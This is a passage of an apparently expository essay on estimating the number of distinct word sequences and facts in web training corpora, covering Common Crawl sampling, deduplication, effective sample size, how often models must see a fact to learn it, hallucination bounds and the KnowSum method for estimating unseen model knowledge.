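One can count distinct kinds in corpora of many sizes and fit a curve, rather than extrapolate from one sample. Silva and Cunha (2025), in *A Scalable Model for Frequency Distribution of Low Occurrence Multi-words*, did this for single words and for sequences of two to six words. They drew files at random from OSCAR, a collection of web text, to build English corpora of 299 million to 373 billion words and a smaller set in German.

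They started from an older model of their own, which assumes that a language has a finite stock V of distinct sequences of a given length. If D is the number of distinct sequences in a corpus of C words, then

dD/dC = g × (D/C) × (V − D)/V

The last factor is the share of the stock that has not yet appeared. While D is small this factor is close to 1, and the equation reduces to Heaps' law with exponent g. As D approaches V, the factor falls toward zero and the curve flattens. The solution is

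D = V / (1 + (hC)^(−g))

where h is a second constant to be fitted.

The older model used the same g and h for corpora of every size. Silva and Cunha let both change with corpus size, fitted them on one set of corpora and tested the predictions on another. The table gives the average error in the predicted number of distinct sequences, including counts of only those that occur at least twice, at least three times and so on.

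| Length of sequence | Older model as published | Older model, refitted | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 57.5% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 words | 34.5% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 6 words | 35.8% | 16.8% | 3.3% |

The new model also predicted how many sequences would occur exactly once, with average errors of 1.3 to 2.2 percent depending on length. It did worst on the smallest German corpus, where the average error for six-word sequences was nearly 10 percent.

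These numbers are impressive, but most of the predictions were for corpus sizes within the range used to fit the model. The fitting set included English corpora of up to 101 billion words, and only two of the test corpora were larger, at 172 billion and 373 billion. For those two, Silva and Cunha counted only single words, because longer sequences took too much computing time. The errors were 0.7 and 1.2 percent. The larger corpus corresponds to a t of about 2.7, so the forecast was good, though it covered only the easiest unit. For longer sequences, the model only interpolated between corpus sizes it had been fitted to.

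The middle column of the table is a reason for caution, because constants that described one set of corpora well did not carry over to another. The published version of the older model, fitted to corpora of up to 8.6 billion words, had an average error of about 3 percent in its original tests. On the new collection, its error for single words was 57.5 percent. Refitting the constants, with the equation unchanged, reduced this to 3.2 percent. The larger corpus sizes caused some of the error, and the different text may have contributed.

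The assumption of a finite stock remains largely untested. The corpus of 82.7 billion words contained 7.6 billion distinct three-word sequences, less than a quarter of the fitted total of 33 billion, and 65 percent of them occurred only once. The curve was still far from flattening. Most of those sequences are probably also new wordings of familiar content, so their number is a poor measure of how much new information a corpus contains.

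### What a web crawl samples

Silva and Cunha could draw files at random because they were sampling from an existing collection. The web has no complete list of pages to sample from. It changes constantly and, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), "is not an enumerable population at any point in time". Most developers who disclose their sources rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.

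For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer about how they choose pages. Their database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and each monthly crawl visits up to about 3 billion. The choice depends mainly on a domain's harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when more domains link to it, directly or through a short chain of other domains. Domains with high scores are more likely to be in the crawl and have more of their pages copied.

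Most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs on servers in the United States and many multilingual sites show American visitors their English pages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found that a site's centrality varies with its language, so a preference for well-linked sites also affects the mix of languages. The New York Times and Facebook, among others, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl's staff reject the idea that they have copied the whole web, and they do not know how representative their archive is.

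Common Crawl publishes a figure that resembles the share of new chants: the share of crawled pages at addresses it had never visited before. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million such pages out of 2.10 billion, or 23 percent. *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 31 percent for May.

These percentages partly reflect the crawler's settings, which give priority to addresses that are new or that it has not visited for some time. A new address can also hold an old text. For both reasons, the percentages are not a discovery rate. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) makes the more general point that Common Crawl's published statistics describe each crawl without modeling what it samples.

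If the crawler has almost no chance of choosing a page on a poorly linked site, the singletons in the crawl contain almost no information about that page. A larger crawl would also have a different mix of pages. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. The rate of new kinds could therefore rise where the formulas predict a fall.

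Developers change the sample again when they filter it. Baack describes common filters that keep only English pages, or only pages that a classifier rates as similar to a reference set such as Wikipedia. A developer who adds a language or loosens the classifier then samples from a different population.

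## How much a larger web corpus repeats itself, measured on FineWeb-Edu

Developers who train on Common Crawl usually delete copied pages first, and their records show how much the crawls repeat one another. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers started with 104 crawls from 2013 to 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for length, language and junk text left 38.7 billion, and removing copies (deduplication) then cut that number by three quarters.

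| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| After filtering | 38.7 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.7 billion |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Copies within a single crawl made up 24 percent of the filtered documents, and copies across crawls another 43 percent. Two documents counted as near copies if they shared about 80 percent of their short token sequences. The count of near copies is probably too low, because Ettinger and colleagues split the documents into 32 parts and searched each part separately. If the split was random, two near copies had only about a 3 percent chance of being in the same part.

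Other collections also contain a lot of repetition. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that repeated crawls of German academic websites yielded 786 million texts, of which 111 million were distinct. Even two crawls made close together overlap. *FLUX* (2026) combined two successive filtered crawls from late 2025, totalling 602 billion tokens, and discarded about 34 percent as near copies. Some of those copies came from within one crawl, so the overlap between the two is smaller than 34 percent.

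The number of new documents each crawl adds depends on the order in which the crawls are processed. *RedPajama* (2024) removed duplicates from its web dataset starting with the newest crawl, so each older crawl kept only documents that no later crawl contained. The count of unique documents fell for older crawls, as expected, but it dropped suddenly for crawls from 2014 to 2017. The paper attributes the sudden drop to a different list of starting addresses for the crawler, which is unrelated to how repetitive the web was.

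### Why small samples look varied

A small sample can miss nearly all the repetition in a collection. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) shows this with a simulated collection of 20 trillion tokens, made up of 100 identical crawls of 200 billion tokens each. Every document has 99 exact copies, yet in a random sample of 1 billion tokens almost every document is unique.

The sample takes one document in 20,000, so it has only about a 0.5 percent chance of including any of a given document's 99 copies. The chance rises to about 39 percent in a sample of 100 billion tokens and to over 99 percent in one of 1 trillion, even though all the samples come from the same collection. The repetition rate in the smallest sample would therefore badly underestimate the rate in a larger one.

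### Nearest neighbours in FineWeb-Edu

Kazdan and colleagues measured how repetition of meaning grows with sample size. They used FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a collection of about 190 million educational web pages. Its makers had already removed copies, so any repetition found is what ordinary deduplication leaves behind.

Kazdan and colleagues used an embedding model to represent the meaning of each document as a list of 768 numbers. These numbers place the document on a high-dimensional sphere, where documents with similar content should lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how close two positions are and equals 1 when they coincide. The researchers drew random samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents, found each document's nearest neighbour within its sample, and averaged the similarities.

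The average should rise somewhat even if no two documents mean the same thing, because more points on a sphere leave less room between them. If N points are scattered evenly in d dimensions, the distance from each to its nearest neighbour shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d). The cosine gap, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, is half the square of that distance. So

average gap ∝ N^(−2/d)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in N shrinks the gap by the same percentage. If d were 50, for example, that would be about 9 percent.

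Kazdan and colleagues fitted power laws to the smaller samples, and the curves matched the data well up to about a million documents. In samples of more than 10 million, the gap shrank much faster than the curves predicted, probably for the same reason as in the FineWeb simulation. If a document has one close match among the 190 million, the chance that a sample includes that match is about 0.5 percent at a million documents and slightly over 50 percent at 100 million.

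When the measurement was repeated on Recycling-the-Web, a collection of 44 million documents written entirely by language models, the break from the power law came at samples about ten times smaller than on FineWeb-Edu. Developers increasingly add such synthetic text to their corpora, and by this measure it repeats itself sooner than web text does.

The average gap is the main evidence for a break. Kazdan and colleagues also measured the share of documents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeded a fixed threshold. This share rose steeply too, but they note that this would also happen with evenly scattered points.

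High similarity is also an imperfect sign that two texts say the same thing. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined 128,408 pairs, each made up of a training text and a test item. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1 percent of pairs were semantic duplicates, and the share rose almost steadily with similarity. That threshold would differ for another embedding model. Two pages on the same topic can have very similar embeddings but contain different facts, so the FineWeb-Edu curve does not show how many documents are semantic duplicates.

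### When a translation acts like a copy

Whether a semantic duplicate is redundant also depends on the model being trained on it. Kazdan and colleagues tested this with gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that determines which way the training algorithm adjusts the model after processing a text. If two documents produce gradients pointing in the same direction, the model would learn much the same thing from each.

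They took 1,000 FineWeb-Edu documents, cut to at most 2,000 tokens each, and translated them into Chinese, French and German. They also made lightly damaged English versions, for instance by deleting 5 percent of the words or capitalizing every other letter. For models of various sizes, they compared the gradient of each original with the gradients of its altered versions and of unrelated English documents.

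In the weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated English page was, because their language or capitalization influenced the gradient more than their content did. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated pages were.

A second measure is the probability that an altered version of a document scores as more similar to the original than an unrelated page does. Early in training it was near 0.5, which is no better than guessing. It rose during training, and larger models reached any given level in fewer steps.

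The experiment did not include paraphrases, which are probably the most common semantic duplicates on the web. Kazdan and colleagues treat paraphrases like translations in their theory, which is plausible but untested here. Even for the strongest models, the finding is only that translations act increasingly like exact copies. A translation can still teach a model something the original did not, such as vocabulary in the other language.

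### The effective number of meanings

To work out the consequences for training, Kazdan and colleagues treat each document as one meaning expressed in one of many possible forms. Let w be the share of documents that have a given meaning. Two documents drawn at random have the same meaning with a probability equal to the sum of w² over all meanings. The effective number of distinct meanings is one over that sum:

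K = 1 / Σw²

If every meaning is equally common, K is simply the number of meanings. If some are much more common than others, K is smaller.

The other ingredient is ρ, the average similarity between the gradients of two different documents with the same meaning. It is 0 for a model that treats them as unrelated and 1 for a model that treats them as exact copies. For n training documents,

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

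The formula comes from averaging the gradients of all n documents. Averaging tends to cancel out the part of each gradient that is unique to one document, but not the part shared by documents with the same meaning. The effective sample size is the number of completely unrelated documents that would give an equally stable average.

Suppose a corpus has an effective number of 100 million meanings, and a model with a ρ of 0.5 trains on a billion of its documents. All three values are invented. Then ρ(n − 1)/K is almost exactly 5, and the effective sample size is a billion divided by 6, or about 170 million. The table compares this model with a weaker one with a ρ of 0.1.

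| Training documents | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 91 million | 67 million |
| 1 billion | 500 million | 170 million |
| 10 billion | 910 million | 196 million |

The effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ, however many documents the developer adds. That limit is 200 million for the stronger model and a billion for the weaker one. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion documents raises the stronger model's effective sample size by only 18 percent. This assumes that the extra documents come from the same mix of meanings, and a new source could raise K.

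Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they tested the idea with exact copies. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, with repeats allowed. Even with a small pool, the smallest models did about as well as models of the same size trained on text with almost no repeats. Larger models did worse than their counterparts, and the gap grew with model size. A developer who tested only small models could therefore miss the problem.

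A formula with three fitted constants predicted the models' losses, which measure their prediction errors, to within 0.8 percent on average. The formula uses K, which nobody knows for a real corpus, so Kazdan and colleagues also estimated K from embeddings. They used the average nearest-neighbour similarity to work out q, the share of documents in a sample of N that have a partner with the same meaning, and then calculated

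K ≈ (N − 1) / (−log(1 − q))

The average error with this estimate was 0.9 percent, which is almost as good. But q is easy to calculate for exact copies, because their similarity is 1. For real semantic duplicates, someone would first have to measure the similarity of a typical pair, perhaps using known translations. Kazdan and colleagues tested the estimate on pools whose size they had chosen, so it is unproven on a natural corpus.

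There is also evidence that restating the same content can help a model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite Common Crawl pages as encyclopedia-style articles or as questions and answers. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on various mixtures of rewritten and ordinary web text. With large amounts of training data, a mixture with one third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on rewritten text gave no such speed-up.

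The rewriting also cleaned up messy pages, which may explain part of the benefit. Still, the result casts doubt on whether exact copies are a good stand-in for restatements, at least for models of this size. Kazdan and colleagues themselves call exact copies a worst-case substitute.

### Rare additions to a repetitive corpus

The effective number of meanings is a poor measure of rare material because squaring the shares lets the common meanings determine almost all of the result. Of the two invented corpora below, the larger adds 899 million documents on familiar subjects and one million documents that each have a unique meaning.

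| | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Common meanings | 1 million, with 99 documents each | 1 million, with 998 documents each |
| Rare meanings | 1 million, with 1 document each | 2 million, with 1 document each |
| Average documents per meaning | 50 | 333 |
| Effective number of meanings (K) | 1.02 million | 1.00 million |

The larger corpus is far more repetitive and has a slightly lower effective number of meanings, but it contains twice as many rare meanings. If a few hundred of the additional rare meanings were hazardous, K would be the same to many decimal places, and the average nearest-neighbour similarity would barely change. Repetition can therefore rise steeply, as Kazdan and colleagues found, while rare meanings continue to be added steadily.

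Kazdan and colleagues' derivation does contain a quantity that tracks rare meanings, 1 − q, which is the share of documents with no partner in the sample. This is the share of singletons, Good's estimate of the missing mass. In the invented example, it falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent even though the number of singletons doubles. Kazdan and colleagues summarize this quantity with K, using an approximation that they say can fail when a few meanings are very common.

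Vocabulary in real corpora shows the same difference between common and rare items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports vocabulary coverage of at least 99.86 percent for all ten of its benchmarks (standard tests), including the school science questions, in 60-billion-token samples from three web corpora. However, these percentages appear to weight each word by how often the benchmark uses it.

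A separate calculation in the same paper counts each distinct word once. Smaller samples from two of the corpora, of about 31 billion and 14 billion tokens, contained only 94 to 96 percent of the distinct words. The missing words made up less than one in 2,000 of all the words in the text. Many are probably misspellings, numbers or odd names, but the gap shows how easily a measure of total text can overlook rare items.

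The share of missing words falls slowly as a corpus grows. In C4, one of the three corpora, the weighted share of missing words for SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 0.15 percent in a sample of 8.5 billion tokens to 0.09 percent in one of 60 billion. The missing share fell by less than half in a sample seven times as large, which fits the slow, continuing growth in vocabulary that Heaps' law describes. Sources also differ in which words they lack. Kang and colleagues found that none of their training sets covered all the tokens that were frequent in their test texts, and that synthetic text had a slightly narrower range of tokens than Common Crawl. A corpus may also contain every word used in a laboratory method without describing the method.

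Common Crawl counts pages at new addresses, but this doesn't measure how much of the text is new. The share of such pages shows no steady decline. It was 30 percent in February 2026, according to Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), and also 30 percent in April, calculated from figures in Common Crawl (2026). After the dip in June, it was about 33 percent in August, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

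Common Crawl also estimates how much page content is new in each crawl, using a digital fingerprint of every page. Old text at a new address doesn't count as new, but an old article with a new date would, because the fingerprint normally changes when any part of the content does. Changes in how Common Crawl finds pages also affect these figures. For example, coverage fell in early 2015, when outside groups stopped regularly donating lists of addresses to visit.

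The remaining stock of human-written text limits how long a corpus can keep growing by adding pages. Kang and colleagues describe the supply of high-quality text as finite but do not estimate its size. Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how much one team could collect. Ettinger and colleagues had about 9 trillion tokens after cleaning eleven years of crawls and several other sources, including scientific papers. That is less than a quarter of the 40 trillion Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout, although Meta's figure includes images and the Olmo 3 team kept only web pages in English.

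A developer who wants a much larger corpus than Olmo 3's therefore has to repeat text, generate it, add languages or loosen the filters. Repeated text adds no new meanings, and text generated by rewriting mostly restates its source. Looser filters could add much more new material, since the Olmo 3 filters discarded 214 billion documents before any check for duplicates. Much of that was surely junk, but the filters selected pages by features such as length, symbols and language, which have little to do with whether a page contains something rare.

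## How often a model must meet a fact to learn it

A looser filter may let a page with a rare fact into the corpus, but a model often won't learn the fact from one page. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used trivia questions to compare what models know with how often their training text mentions it. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that name both Dante and Florence. They ran name-recognition software on five corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks.

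The count is rough, because a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent of the documents contained the answer and another 27 percent had some relevant information.

Even so, accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those that had about ten thousand.

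Questions about obscure things don't seem to be harder in themselves. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models given the right paragraph from Wikipedia.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the link directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions. This removed about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. On questions that had few, the deletion made little difference because the first model had mostly failed them too.

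### What a larger corpus adds

Kandpal and colleagues expected little improvement from a corpus five times the size, and BLOOM's results help explain why. Its accuracy rose 30 percentage points with a thousandfold increase in relevant documents, or about 10 points for each factor of ten. At that rate, five times as many documents about every fact would add about 7 points.

They also doubted that a more varied corpus would help, because the same facts were common in corpora collected by different groups. They ranked the trivia questions by number of relevant documents in each corpus and compared the rankings. The correlations among ROOTS, The Pile, C4 and OpenWebText were between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Wikipedia's correlations with these four were between 0.87 and 0.91.

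These correlations are weaker evidence about rare facts than they seem. Most of the questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and the researchers dropped any question for which they found none. The comparison therefore can't show how many facts are in one corpus but missing from another, which an accumulation curve would measure. Two corpora can also rank facts identically even if one mentions each fact five times as often.

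### Larger models need fewer mentions

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. Extending the line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people, though they give the figure as a quadrillion (10¹⁵) in their introduction. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a very large model by current standards, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

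In more recent studies, larger models also do better on rare facts, but the studies differ on how much those models still miss. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text, about five billion tokens. They counted the sentences that name both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for four model designs, each at roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters. A fact counts as rare if it has fewer than 1,024 matching sentences.

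| Design | Rare facts, smaller model | Rare facts, larger model | Common facts, smaller model | Common facts, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

The larger model did better on rare facts in all four designs, but on common facts in only two. Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x matching sentences:

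probability = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means the model learns more from each sentence. For the larger Llama model α is 0.12, which gives a probability of a correct answer of 12 percent with no matching sentences, 19 percent with one, 34 percent with ten and 49 percent with a hundred. Some of these correct answers are guesses, and the curve is too low for common facts. On this evidence, each mention of a fact slightly improves the odds that the model answers correctly, and there is no particular number of mentions at which the model learns it.

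Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can start learning facts abruptly as their share of the training text grows. They wrote biographies of 320,000 invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into web text from FineWeb-Edu. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less. Its accuracy began to climb once they made up more than 30 percent.

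Longer training did not help. With the share at 20 percent, the model's accuracy was still near zero after it had met each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues argue that a model has limited capacity, which training uses wherever it reduces prediction error most. In a small model, common patterns in web text use up the capacity first. Whether the model learns a fact then depends on the fact's frequency, meaning its share of the training text, rather than on how many times the model has met it. They derived a threshold frequency for learning a fact, which falls as a power of model size. In an experiment with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was about 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

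If the corpus grows tenfold and the model stays the same size, a fact needs ten times as many mentions to stay above the threshold. If the model also grows tenfold, the fact needs about 30 percent fewer mentions than it did originally. Both figures assume that the exponent holds far beyond the models Gu and colleagues trained, and that models learn real facts the same way they learn tidy, invented biographies. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of knowledge may have different thresholds.

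A model can also learn fewer rare facts when its corpus contains more of them. In another experiment, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers removed half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, keeping the share of biographies in the text the same, accuracy rose to 37 percent. A small model might therefore learn very few of the new facts in a corpus that gains many, each mentioned once or twice.

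### Evidence from current models

Most current models have closed training corpora, so researchers have to use a stand-in for how often a fact appears in them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used the number of publications on a topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance.

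Across 16 models of known size, parameter count and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in scores. According to the fitted formula, a model ten times larger should score the same on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer publications. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median paper that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

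Very rare topics were still difficult. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the school dropout topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The comparison is a little unfair because ten correct references on that topic would be nearly a third of everything published on it. The study is also correlational, and a topic with more publications has more facts as well as more text about each.

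Models sometimes fail to retrieve a fact they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

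The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. One of them was Gemini 3 Pro, and the table compares its results on facts from the least-read and most-read fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Least-read pages | Most-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |

When models trained to reason through intermediate text did so before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they could not recall directly.

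These results make the old estimate of a quintillion parameters look too pessimistic. But a page that few people read may still appear often in a corpus. Other sites copy Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues chose it partly because developers probably prioritize it. A fact from a single forum post has neither advantage, so models could store a much smaller share of such facts.

### Rare species in a collection of images

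An experiment with images shows how much the mix of training data matters. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes a test with a smaller version of Seed1.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance that accepts images as well as text. The test used a collection of 161.9 million images of 366,600 living species. A few species account for a large part of the collection, and many have only a few images. The researchers trained a separate model on each of three selections from the collection, using the same number of tokens each time, and asked the models to identify species.

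| Selection | Common species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|
| 46 million images at random | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| 46 million, at most 1,000 per species | 79.2% | 44.9% |
| 15 million, at most 100 per species, seen three times | 60.3% | 89.4% |

Capping the common species at 1,000 images quadrupled accuracy on rare species without reducing accuracy on the common ones. But the capped selection can keep every image of a rare species, while a random selection takes only 28 percent of the images of each species. The model trained on the capped selection therefore had more images of rare species to learn from, so its higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model trained on the random selection had seen those species and failed to learn them.

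The last two rows make a better comparison because a species with fewer than 100 images should have the same images in both selections. Even so, accuracy on rare species doubled when the model saw them three times and saw fewer images of everything else. The model trained on the second selection failed to identify more than half of the rare test items, even though images of those species were in its training data.

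For this reason, ByteDance Seed duplicated text about underrepresented subjects in its main training data. Duplication can increase a model's knowledge of rare subjects without adding new documents.

### Facts seen once and facts made up

Models also produce false statements about rare subjects, and how often they do so is mathematically related to Good's estimate of the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their argument concerns calibrated models. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability are, on average, equally common in real text.

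Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By Good's formula, the next birthday statement someone writes has about a 20 percent chance of being about a person whose birthday is not in the corpus. About 20 percent of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates must therefore also be about such people. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no information about which of the 365 dates is right.

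The general result is a lower bound:

share of made-up facts ≥ (facts seen exactly once ÷ all fact statements) − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the corpus grows and as the possible falsehoods outnumber the facts. The bound uses the singletons only to estimate how many facts the corpus lacks, so it doesn't imply that models get wrong the facts they have seen once. It would still hold if a model memorized all 2,000 of those birthdays.

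Kalai and Vempala argue that some facts appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web, because developers remove duplicates, many unremarkable facts in documents like meeting notes are never repeated, and under power laws such as Zipf's the share of things seen once often stays constant as a collection grows. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) adds that a developer can observe and change this share through the structure of the training data.

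The bound doesn't make fabrication inevitable, because it applies to models before post-training, and post-training can reduce made-up facts, though it makes the model less calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know", and points out that a model that always said this would make no errors. The paper also proves that some calibrated model comes close to the bound, so the bound could not be much higher in general.

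The bound also doesn't explain why models invent scholarly references, since most papers appear in a corpus more than once. The smallest Llama model in Smith and colleagues' study produced 215 references, of which only 22 were verifiable. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which would fit the improvement with model size.

A model's fluent answer about a rare subject is weak evidence that its training corpus covered that subject. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on nonexistent concepts and reports that the models behave much as they do on rare real ones.

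### Knowledge that no single document contains

A model can also know things that no document in its corpus states. GPT-2's French is the best-known case. Its developers removed pages in other languages, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports that a later search found only 10 megabytes of French, about 500 times less than researchers then normally used to train translation models without paired examples. Some of it was in English sentences, such as one Rathi and Radford quote in which the speaker switches to French to say he is no fool.

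GPT-2 could nevertheless translate a little. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, it scored 11.5 when translating French into English, while the best system trained without paired examples scored 33.5. It scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary.

Ten megabytes is still well over a million words, and common French words would occur in it thousands of times. The case shows that a model can learn a skill from scattered fragments after a filter has removed the documents devoted to it, but not that a model can learn an isolated fact from one fragment.

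A model may also be able to infer a fact that no page states. If one page says that a lighthouse stands on a certain island, and another says that the island belongs to Norway, the model may be able to say which country the lighthouse is in. There is some evidence that this happens, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary recall. In Calderon and colleagues' study, generating intermediate text allowed the reasoning models to answer questions about 5 to 20 percent of the facts they appeared not to have stored, though the researchers warn that the models may have stored some of these.

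The evidence is clearer for knowledge that follows a rule. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of calculating the slope between two points to a mathematics corpus, then tested models trained on it with randomly chosen points. The models could calculate the slope once the examples were frequent enough. There are about 100 million possible pairs of points, so most of the test questions were probably new to the models.

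Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from rule-governed ones. Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday, so a model has to find it in the corpus, but anyone who knows the method can calculate a slope. Practical instructions often combine both kinds. An expert baker could work out most of an unfamiliar bread recipe, but not an odd step that another baker discovered by accident.

### What to count

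Most of the new facts that an unseen-species estimator forecasts will still be rare in the larger corpus, so they are the ones a model is least likely to learn. A fact mentioned five times in the old corpus and fifty times in the new one adds nothing to the accumulation curve, although a model may now learn it for the first time. The curve also omits skills built up from fragments.

A more useful forecast would be how many facts a corpus mentions at least some minimum number of times. Silva and Cunha's model already forecasts this for word sequences. For facts, the right minimum is unknown, and it would differ between language models trained on the same corpus. A larger model needs fewer mentions, restatements may help more than exact copies, and a developer can choose to repeat rare material. Even a perfect count of the distinct facts in a corpus would therefore not determine how many a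 given language model had learned.

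## Estimating what a model knows but has not shown

Researchers can also sample answers from the trained model instead of studying its corpus. In June 2025, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* introduced one such method, KnowSum, which estimates how many theorems or diseases a model could name if someone kept asking.

### The five steps of KnowSum

The researchers began by sending a model the same prompt many times. For theorems, they asked for 20 names per prompt and encouraged variety, including lesser-known theorems. They sent this prompt 30,000 times, requesting 600,000 names in total. For diseases, they requested 50 names 3,000 times, or 150,000 in total.

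The second step removes invalid answers. A theorem must have a page on Wikipedia or in one of two mathematics databases, and a disease must match an entry in the Disease Ontology, a public catalogue of 11,872 human diseases. The third step merges different names for the same thing, so "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" count as one. The fourth step counts how many theorems the model named once, twice and so on, in a table like Corbet's.

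In the last step, the smoothed version of Good and Toulmin's estimator turns this table into a forecast of how many new theorems would turn up in further sampling. The extrapolation factor t is 100, so the theorem forecast covers another 60 million requested names. The estimated total is the number of kinds already named plus the forecast, and the "seen knowledge ratio" is the share of that total already named:

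seen knowledge ratio = kinds named ÷ (kinds named + forecast of new kinds)

The table gives the results for seven of the nine models tested.

| Model | Diseases named | Estimated total | Share seen | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 763 | 763 | 100% | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
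| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 | 54% | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 523 | 706 | 74% | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 298 | 306 | 97% | 100 | 515 | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 213 | 686 | 31% | 120 | 201 | 60% |

All nine models are now old. The newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025.

Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases, and the forecast adds nearly 5,800 more, which would bring the total to almost two-thirds of the catalogue. The forecast adds none for Qwen2.5 7B, which named 763.

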